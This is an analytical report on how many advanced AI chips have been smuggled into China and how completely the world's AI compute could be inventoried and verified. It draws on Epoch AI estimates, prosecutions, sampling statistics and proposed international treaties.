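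Smuggling here means moving chips across a border in breach of export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but other countries don't necessarily treat this trade as a crime. Selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers there can advertise them openly. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does prosecute fraud.

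When a Chinese company uses chips in a Malaysian data center by renting them, the chips stay where they are, and the owner and address in the register remain correct. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026, when the remote-access rule began requiring licenses for some of the data centers involved.

### How much may have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China by the end of 2025 (90 percent interval), with a median of 660,000. The range is roughly 1.5 to 8 percent of the world stock of about 20 million.

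Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of China's own stock. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by buying chips legally or making them itself. Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 account for about 700,000 of that, which leaves roughly 400,000 from official purchases. H20s made up more than half of those purchases. If the median smuggling estimate is right, smugglers supplied China with more computing capacity than Nvidia's and AMD's official sales did.

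These chips are already in the world total, so an investigator should subtract them from another owner's holdings rather than add them to the total. Epoch AI doesn't model smuggled chips in its ownership data, so it assigns them to other owners. Most of them are probably among the roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia capacity for which it has no full list of owners. If all of them are, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of that capacity at the median estimate and nearly two-thirds at the upper end.

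### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted. It covers 12 cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, described below, account for about 90 percent of the computing capacity.

Most of the allegations are unproven, and one case that ended in a conviction is much smaller. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over shipments of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case, the number that reached China according to the plea agreement. Prosecutors said Hao Global had almost no assets and that more than $50 million in transfers tied to China had funded the scheme. Payment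 records can therefore show that a buyer is acting for someone else.

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to allow for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

Total smuggled = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000. The rest of its estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected.

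| Share that comes to light | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 191,000 |
| 25 percent | 612,000 |
| 10 percent | 1.53 million |

This is a simplified version of Epoch AI's simulation, which gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate reproduces almost the whole interval. The central value of 25 percent comes partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI expects it to be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a regular smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments. (Its main text gives 80 percent as the upper end of the range, but a note gives 60 percent.)

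### Counting sellers in China

The second estimate starts from the Chinese market:

Total smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through sellers

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors that claimed to sell restricted chips, and its reporters spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that made the same claim and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described an order of 2,000. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the reporting does little to narrow the total.

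Epoch AI allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking H20 exports. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months, nearly $400 million through one company. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through sellers and that Chinese users arrange the rest themselves. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

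Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving the first more weight. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval. It may be too narrow, because both estimates rely heavily on press reports and several cases appear in both, so they could share mistakes.

### Other estimates

Grunewald and Fist had already estimated smuggling in 2024, in a working paper that CNAS (2025) published. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers could also have listed the same chips.

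CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China that year. The table compares its median estimate with Epoch AI's and with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, using the figures Epoch AI gives for all three.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
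|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

For 2024, the estimates differ more in computing capacity than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 percent for Grunewald and Fist. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk does. The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI used their ranges for the number of sellers and the chips each one sold.

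US officials' 2025 estimate of how many restricted Nvidia chips had reached China was far lower, at about 25,000, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, which cites Bloomberg. That estimate is hard to believe if the allegations in the Supermicro indictment are true. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million of servers were diverted in a few weeks, which would be about 16,000 chips at the average value per chip that Epoch AI uses for the case.

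### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the company sent many of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million were allegedly shipped to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

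The defendants allegedly falsified documents to make the Southeast Asian company look like the final user, so Supermicro's sales records would have shown a matching order, delivery and customer. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, says the buyer didn't have the capacity to store or use that many servers. An auditor could have noticed this by comparing the company's purchases with the space and power in its data centers.

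Prosecutors say the defendants prepared non-working replica servers with false labels for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025 and later for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded some of the preparations. An inspector who only counted servers and read their serial numbers could have found nothing missing.

Supermicro has stressed that it is not a defendant. Fox News reported in March that the company had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the contractor. According to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, Supermicro said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior management didn't know about the alleged scheme.

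In October Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea makes it much more likely that the diversion happened, but it doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on November 2, and that Chang remained a fugitive. It also reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

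### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a less certain case. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia cataloged the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000, or 37 percent, were unaccounted for.

Here, finding the gap required comparing import records with a count at the data centers. Megaspeed's accounts wouldn't have helped much. Khaleej Times reports that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, which fits large equipment purchases but doesn't show where the equipment was.

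The missing chips were not necessarily in China. Some could have been in storage, at a site Nvidia hadn't visited, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere. The count might also have been done before the last imports arrived. Renting can't explain the gap, because rented chips would still have been in the data centers. Because of these uncertainties, Epoch AI lets the number that reached China vary from zero to 50,000.

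Business Standard's *Explained* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with the laws on shipping advanced technology. In November 2026, the company said it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. Nvidia has previously said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware.

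The US government's inquiry has used much the same method as Bloomberg's comparison. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but its joint statement with Commerce in November 2026 announced no charges against the company.

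Later that month, Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliated companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It cited the risk that they could be involved in diverting advanced chips, not a finding that they had been. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that Commerce will now normally refuse licenses for sales to them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's investigation was continuing, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

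Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported chips it had imported. The ministry says it never granted the subsidiary an export permit. However, Malaysia has only required permits for these chips since July 2025, so the lack of one doesn't show whether the subsidiary re-exported any before then.

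National trade data show a much larger gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the mismatch, because smugglers have more reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs. If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, at the value per chip used for the Supermicro case, it would represent about 100,000 chips. Adding these to the chips in the alleged cases could count some servers twice. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how the two countries classify goods or record shipments through a third country. Neither country's total identifies the company that first bought the servers.

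## How complete an accounting from records could be

Factory records, invoices, customs declarations and data-center lists each cover part of a chip's life. An auditor can combine them in one balance:

Chips in use = chips made − unsold − in transit − failed or retired

Suppose a designer has had 1 million chips made. It still holds 40,000 of them, another 60,000 are on their way to customers, and owners have scrapped 20,000, so 880,000 should be in use. If owners declare only 850,000, the residual is 30,000 chips, or 3 percent of production.

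The auditor can find this residual only because somebody counted the chips in use separately. Nobody has done that for most of the world, so outsiders estimate the number in use by subtracting everything else from the total. This method never leaves a residual, because it counts any missing chip as in use.

### A balance for March 2026

The table applies the balance to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by March 31, 2026, according to Epoch AI.

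| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made | 22.5–23.1 million |
| Unsold at Nvidia | 2.3–2.9 million |
| Sold | 20.2 million |
| In transit or awaiting installation | 1.7–4.1 million |
| Failed or retired | 0.2–1.3 million |
| In use | 14.8–18.3 million |

The unsold chips in the table are the 700,000 H200s and 640,000 to 860,000 Blackwells that Nvidia probably held in January, with each Blackwell counted as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The table assumes that this stock had changed little by March and leaves out other companies' stocks, which are harder to estimate.

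The range for chips in transit depends on the delay between sale and first use. In an older analysis of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI assumed three months. For CoreWeave in late 2025, Epoch AI assumed only about five weeks. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the share sold in the last t years is:

Share = 1 − 2.5^(−t)

This gives 20 percent for a three-month delay and 8 percent for a five-week delay. The delay therefore matters more than failures and retirements. But chips awaiting installation still exist, and their owners could start using them within weeks. A starting inventory should therefore list them with a warehouse address.

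None of these ranges includes the uncertainty in the 20.2 million itself.

### Failure and retirement

Published failure rates are much higher than the rate at which chips leave service. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a report by IBM that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month. That would add up to 24 to 60 percent a year if nothing failed twice. IBM can't have been permanently losing hardware that fast, so much of it must have returned to service. Many of the failures needed vendor repair.

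To estimate how long GPUs last, Epoch AI compared two other sets of data. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 268 GPU-related failures, which works out to about nine years:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 268 failures = 3,301 days

Epoch AI treats both figures as lower limits on a GPU's life, because a failed GPU may work again after a restart or repair. It assumed an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Its newer sales database gives a likely range of three to six years.

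Owners also retire working chips, and the timing depends on the market. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs in 2023 but would retire none in 2026, because customers still wanted older models.

A retired chip may also end up in another company's data center. An auditor should therefore subtract a chip only when there is evidence that it was destroyed or no longer works. Otherwise the second owner's chips would be missing from the balance. An auditor who counts by site can make the opposite error, counting the same chip twice if the list still includes the old data center. Epoch AI admits that this probably happens in its cluster data, because closures are harder to track than openings. It estimates that second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of total capacity.

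Errors about old chips have little effect on estimates of total capacity because the stock is growing so quickly. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chips more than three years old make up 6.4 percent of all capacity ever sold, chips more than four years old 2.6 percent, and chips more than five years old 1 percent. The table uses the three-year and five-year figures for its retirement range. Both are slightly too high for this purpose, because Epoch AI's total leaves out chips sold before 2022. Growth was also faster than 2.5-fold in some years. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold in 2023.

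This effect can be strong. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's older Volta chips made up 96 percent of the company's installed AI capacity in early 2020 but only 2 percent at the end of 2024, although about three-quarters of the Volta capacity was still in service then.

Old chips make up a larger share of devices than of capacity, since newer chips are much more powerful. If the number of chips grew by only half each year, chips more than four years old would be about 20 percent of all devices ever sold. A list of every device would therefore need good retirement records.

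Owners also need spare chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a US research system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. It projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to make up for failures. An auditor who counted only busy machines could miss these spares.

### The known errors

Outsiders can compare an estimate with a total from the company for three kinds of chip. The table also includes the designers that Epoch AI doesn't track.

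| Estimate | Epoch AI | Company | Error in number of chips | Error in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, outside China | 4.3 million | 4.0 million | About 8 percent high | +300,000 |
| Blackwell, outside China | 2.54 million | 3.0 million | 15 percent low | −1,150,000 |
| Trainium2, original estimate | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | About 80 percent high | +730,000 |
| Untracked designers | Not counted | – | – | Under 10 percent of the world stock missing |

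The first three errors almost cancel when measured by capacity, leaving a shortfall of only 120,000 H100-equivalents. A world total can therefore be fairly accurate despite large errors about individual products, and correcting one of those errors can make the total worse. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's figure for Trainium2, which leaves the two Nvidia errors and raises the shortfall to 850,000.

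The Trainium2 estimate was the only one of the three that Epoch AI published before the company gave its total, and it was the least accurate. This is only one case, and Amazon's chips are harder to count than Nvidia's. Still, it is a reason for caution about estimates of Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends, since neither company has published a total.

The limit of 10 percent for untracked designers is a judgment by Epoch AI, which describes its research on most of them as limited. Intel, one of these designers, missed its target of $500 million in sales of its Gaudi AI chips in 2024, then predicted sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. On paper, a Gaudi 3 is roughly equal to an H100, so even 250,000 would be only about 1 percent of the world stock. Intel probably sold fewer, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025.

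Epoch AI also reasons that it would have heard more about any other designer whose AI chip business was as large as AMD's. This argument is good when applied to companies seeking customers and investors, but weaker for a designer that supplies a single government or wants to avoid attention.

### When agreement misleads

Estimates that agree may all depend on the same source. For example, Epoch AI's packaging and memory figures come from its own sales estimates, so comparing them with world supply can only show that the sales estimates are possible.

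The original Trainium2 estimate would have passed this test even if Amazon had received all 1.1 million extra chips in 2025. A Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100, so at 80 GB per chip and $15 per gigabyte, the extra chips would have needed $1.3 billion of HBM. About $3.5 billion of the 2025 HBM market was unassigned. At 15 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, the chips would have needed about 77,000 CoWoS wafers, and about 84,000 were unassigned.

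A check on CoreWeave has a similar weakness. Epoch AI estimated that the company had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. It then multiplied CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by the ratio of computing capacity to power at Stargate Abilene, 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The result, 734,000, was only 6 percent lower. But Epoch AI had used much the same method to estimate how much power a Blackwell needs at both companies' sites, so an error in that method could skew both figures in the same direction.

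Analysts also use each other's work. Epoch AI says that it relies significantly on the research that other analysts make public. A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If n analysts have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two of their errors, the error of their average is:

Error of the average = error of one estimate × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If five analysts are each typically wrong by 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 9 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because they mostly talk to the same suppliers, the average is typically wrong by about 18 percent, hardly better than one analyst's estimate. Nobody has measured the real correlation. An auditor would learn more from two companies that record the same chips for different reasons, such as a seller that wants payment and a buyer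 that wants to pay only for what it received.

### Estimating what two lists miss

With two lists of serial numbers, an auditor can also estimate how many chips are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. For chips, if the two lists contain n1 and n2 chips, the estimated total is:

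N = n1 × n2 ÷ overlap

Suppose a vendor's shipping list has 900,000 chips, the owners' declarations have 800,000, and 750,000 appear on both:

N = 900,000 × 800,000 ÷ 750,000 = 960,000

The shipping list includes 750,000 of the 800,000 declared chips, or 93.75 percent. If it includes the same share of all chips, its 900,000 entries imply a total of 960,000 chips. The two lists together contain 950,000 different chips, so about 10,000 would be on neither.

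This only works if being on one list makes a chip no more likely to be on the other. Chips at a large public company are likely to be on both lists, while hidden chips are likely to be on neither. Suppose the example included another 50,000 hidden chips that were on neither list. The estimate would still be 960,000, but the true total would be 1,010,000, and 60,000 chips would be missing from both lists instead of 10,000.

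The estimate can be too low even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose hyperscalers own 800,000 chips and small companies own 200,000. Each of the two lists includes 95 percent of the hyperscalers' chips and 50 percent of the small companies', and within each group the omissions on one list are unrelated to those on the other. Each list then has 860,000 chips, and 772,000 are on both. The formula gives about 958,000, but the true total is 1 million.

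The auditor could correct this error by applying the formula to the two groups separately:

Hyperscalers: 760,000 × 760,000 ÷ 722,000 = 800,000

Small companies: 100,000 × 100,000 ÷ 50,000 = 200,000

Dividing the chips into groups doesn't help with chips that had no chance of appearing on either list. For those, the auditor needs a record that the owner can't influence, such as the foundry's count of good dies.

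Mistakes in matching have the opposite effect. If typing errors hid 1 percent of the 750,000 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise by about 10,000, and the auditor would look for chips that don't exist.

### Coverage from public data

The estimates of count and owner coverage below are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

Public data probably reveal the existence of 85 to 95 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Untracked designers could account for up to 10 percent, and the shortfall in the Nvidia counts for around 5 percent. The public estimates contain no serial numbers, so they give a rough count of B200s, for example, but can't be used to identify individual chips.

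Probably 70 to 80 percent of the world stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, could be traced to a known owner. The five hyperscalers account for 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 8 to 10 percent. The traceable share is a little lower if the world stock includes chips from untracked designers. This estimate treats a company as the owner even where a financing company holds the legal title.

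Site coverage has improved the most. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper on large AI computing clusters, used a dataset that covered 10 to 20 percent of capacity. By December 2026, Epoch AI's data-center database covered 46 percent.

### Coverage with access to company ledgers

At least the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would have to take part in any effort to compel chip designers, factories, memory makers, server assemblers and data-center owners to disclose their records, since most of the designers and suppliers are based there. The next table assumes that these three and most other countries cooperate but China doesn't. The regional shares are the customs-based estimates given earlier, and the coverage figures are judgments.

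| Where the chips are | Share of capacity | Count coverage | Owner coverage | Site coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 98–99% | 97–99% | 95–98% |
| China | 10% | 50–70% | 15–25% | 5–10% |
| Elsewhere | 18% | 97–99% | 80–92% | 75–90% |
| World | 100% | 93–96% | 86–90% | 82–88% |

Coverage should be highest in the United States because most of the capacity there belongs to a few large companies with detailed asset registers. Errors would come mainly from outdated addresses, leased equipment and small owners. Coverage would be lower elsewhere because more of the chips belong to small cloud companies and some recorded buyers have allegedly passed chips on to China.

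By the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. Nvidia and AMD chips made up about 60 percent of these, so they would appear in foreign factories' records. But only the chips sold officially, less than a quarter of the total, would appear under a Chinese buyer. Foreign records would rarely show an address in China, although researchers can find some sites by other means. For example, Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

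If China also opened its companies' ledgers, foundry and designer records might raise count coverage there to between 90 and 98 percent. Owner coverage might reach 80 to 95 percent and site coverage 75 to 90 percent. Chinese owners of smuggled chips might be willing to declare them, since buying them isn't necessarily a crime in China. The next table compares the world totals.

| Records available | Count coverage | Owner coverage | Site coverage |
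|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 85–95% | 70–80% | 46% (30–79%) |
| Company ledgers, without China | 93–96% | 86–90% | 82–88% |
| Company ledgers, with China | 97–99% | 92–97% | 89–96% |

All the ledger figures assume that companies keep honest records. Inspections would have to test that.

### Whether this is enough for a 90 or 99 percent cut

Buterin's proposal is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. For AI chips, the size of a cut depends on two things:

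Cut = site coverage × share of the registered capacity that stops

If every registered chip stops completely, a 90 percent cut needs site coverage of at least 90 percent, and a 99 percent cut needs at least 99 percent. If only 95 percent of the registered capacity stops, a 90 percent cut needs site coverage of almost 95 percent. Knowing that a chip exists, or which company owns it, isn't enough if nobody can find it or check that it has stopped.

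Public data fall well short of both the 90 and 99 percent thresholds. Company ledgers without China would probably fall short of 90 percent, since even perfect site coverage everywhere else would bring the world figure to only about 91 percent. With China included, a 90 percent cut looks feasible but not certain, while a 99 percent cut does not look feasible on these estimates.

A 99 percent cut leaves very little room for error. Extrapolating from March at 2.5-fold growth a year gives a world stock of about 37 million H100-equivalents at the start of December 2026, and 1 percent of that is 370,000. Colossus 2 alone has almost four times as much. Four unregistered sites the size of Horinger would exceed the limit. So would the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, even if no one had smuggled any since.

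The work done by AI chips could also fall by less than their capacity. If owners of unregistered chips went from using them 80 percent of the time to using them constantly, the remaining 10 percent of capacity would do 12.5 percent of the world's earlier work.

If the register recorded the site of every new chip, coverage would improve as the world stock grew. The table assumes that total capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that no chips retire.

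| Site coverage on opening day | Time to reach 90 percent | Time to reach 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 46 percent | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 85 percent | 5 months | 3 years |
| 93 percent | Already reached | 2.1 years |

Compared with starting from nothing, starting from today's public data would save only about eight months, while starting from company ledgers would save about two years. Both figures apply only if China also registers its new chips. If China stayed outside the register and continued to receive a tenth of new capacity, site coverage would level off at about 90 percent.

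## Checking declarations against the records

To turn an estimate of the world's AI chips into a starting inventory, an authority would choose a date and have every owner declare the chips it held that day. Each entry would give the chip's serial number, its site, and whether it was running, stored or broken. Chip designers, packaging plants, memory makers and server assemblers would let the authority examine their ledgers for earlier years. The authority would match the ledgers to the declarations and ask about every chip that appeared in one set of records but not the other. Inspectors would then test both the ledgers and the declarations.

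A declaration is incorrect if it lists chips that aren't there, and incomplete if it leaves out chips the owner has. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat correctness and completeness as separate problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. They point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the easiest way around it. A perfect check of declared chips would therefore achieve little if nobody looked for undeclared ones.

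### What 300 checks can show

Inspectors can't examine 20 million chips, but they can test a declaration's correctness with a random sample. If f is the share of declared chips that are missing and n is the number of chips the inspectors check, their chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a chip that is present, and the inspectors find nothing only if this happens n times in a row. If 1 percent of the chips are missing and they check 300:

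1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 = 0.951, or about 95 percent

Inspectors need more checks to detect a smaller missing share, but the size of the declaration hardly matters. A sample of 300 works about as well for 20 million chips as for 100,000.

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 20 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 million | 29 |
| 1 percent | 200,000 | 299 |
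| 0.1 percent | 20,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 2,000 | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that inspectors pick each chip separately from the whole list. In practice, they would probably save time by visiting a few data centers and checking many chips at each. Suppose 100 sites each declare the same number of chips, and one is empty. Inspectors who check 30 chips at each of 10 random sites also make 300 checks, but have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the empty site.

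The formula also assumes that inspectors can always recognize a missing chip. Replica servers like those in the Supermicro case could pass a label check. If inspectors detect a fake only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of exposing the problem instead of 95 percent, and inspectors would need about 600 checks to reach 95 percent.

### Sampling for undeclared chips

None of these checks can reveal a chip that the owner did not declare. Suppose a company has 1 million chips, declares 900,000 and keeps the other 100,000 in a warehouse. Every declared chip is in its place, so f is zero, and inspectors could check all 900,000 and find nothing wrong.

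To test completeness, inspectors have to start from something other than the owner's list.

| Inspectors pick chips from | They look for each chip in | What a mismatch reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's declaration | The declared site | A declared chip that is missing |
| The racks at a declared site | The owner's declaration | An undeclared chip at a known site |
| A supplier's sales ledger | All owners' declarations | A sold chip that nobody declared |
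| A packaging plant's output records | The designer's sales and stock records | A finished chip that the designer left out |

The same formula applies to every row. If the supplier's ledger lists all of the company's 1 million chips, a tenth of its entries will be missing from the declarations, and checking 29 random entries gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. An authority with both full lists could compare them directly, so sampling is useful when a company or government won't hand over the whole ledger.

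A chip that appears on no ledger and is at no known site would escape all four tests. Proposals for international agreements differ on how to look for such chips and how many a search is likely to find.

### Three proposals

Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report their data centers and count the AI chips in them. Inspectors would confirm that a random sample of the expected chips was present, and cameras could then watch for removals. They warn that getting started may be "quite difficult" because millions of chips already exist and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. They hope that new laws, intelligence work and the small number of chip producers would help locate a significant fraction of them.

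Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because a useful data center could be small. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10. Twenty such clusters could do a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat would do this even if splitting up the work made it 30 percent more expensive. A search for buildings would also turn up mostly ordinary data centers, since AI used less than a fifth of the industry's power when they wrote. The case for tracking is weaker for chips already sold, because sales records don't show where resold and smuggled chips went.

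A year later, Scher co-wrote a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would require every set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the size of training run that the treaty bans. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

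Under the draft, each country has 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and quantity of its chips, and serial numbers "where available." It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, which prevents an owner from writing off a chip and then repairing it.

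The draft proposes finding older chips by combining mandatory reporting with sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers "covering the previous few years." Its schedule starts with the largest clusters.

| Deadline | Clusters that authorities should have found |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Over 100 |
| Year 2 | Over 16 |

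This schedule doesn't fit the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips. Two years looks more realistic for the small clusters, since the authors expect those below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They also expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for Nvidia chips bought openly, but less so for chips that a country makes itself or for the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that the authors think smugglers have brought into China.

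Baker and colleagues set a higher threshold. They want to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so small owners could be exempt. Their plan has six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips to record either network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and searches for hidden sites are only supplements, because a state could put a data center underground or underwater, or divide it into small clusters.

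Some of the six layers are less useful than others for finding old chips. Security features can't help with chips made before those features were introduced, and nobody can attach a sensor to a chip they haven't found. Baker and colleagues also propose tracing random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They call existing chips "a challenge" for this method, but think inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of these chips retroactively. When sales records no longer show where chips went, the search depends on people who know about the hidden chips.

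| | Scher and Thiergart | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest holding covered | Left open | Just over 16 H100-equivalents | Thousands of chips |
| Main ways to find old chips | Self-reports, inspections, intelligence | Mandatory reports, past sales records, inspections, intelligence | Retroactive tracing, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |
| Old chips they expect to find | A significant fraction | All but an insignificant number | Perhaps many |

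The proposals also imply different standards of success. Buterin's emergency cut depends on the share of computing power that stops. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. An inventory that located 99 percent of the world stock in December 2026 would be very good by Buterin's standard, but it would still leave 370,000 H100-equivalents unlocated, enough for more than 23,000 clusters of 16.

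### South Africa's declaration

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with material made before they arrived. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of South Africa's six nuclear weapons and a partly built seventh, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that September. In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, an inspector recalled that South Africa had already melted the bomb material into ingots, which it presented as part of its initial inventory.

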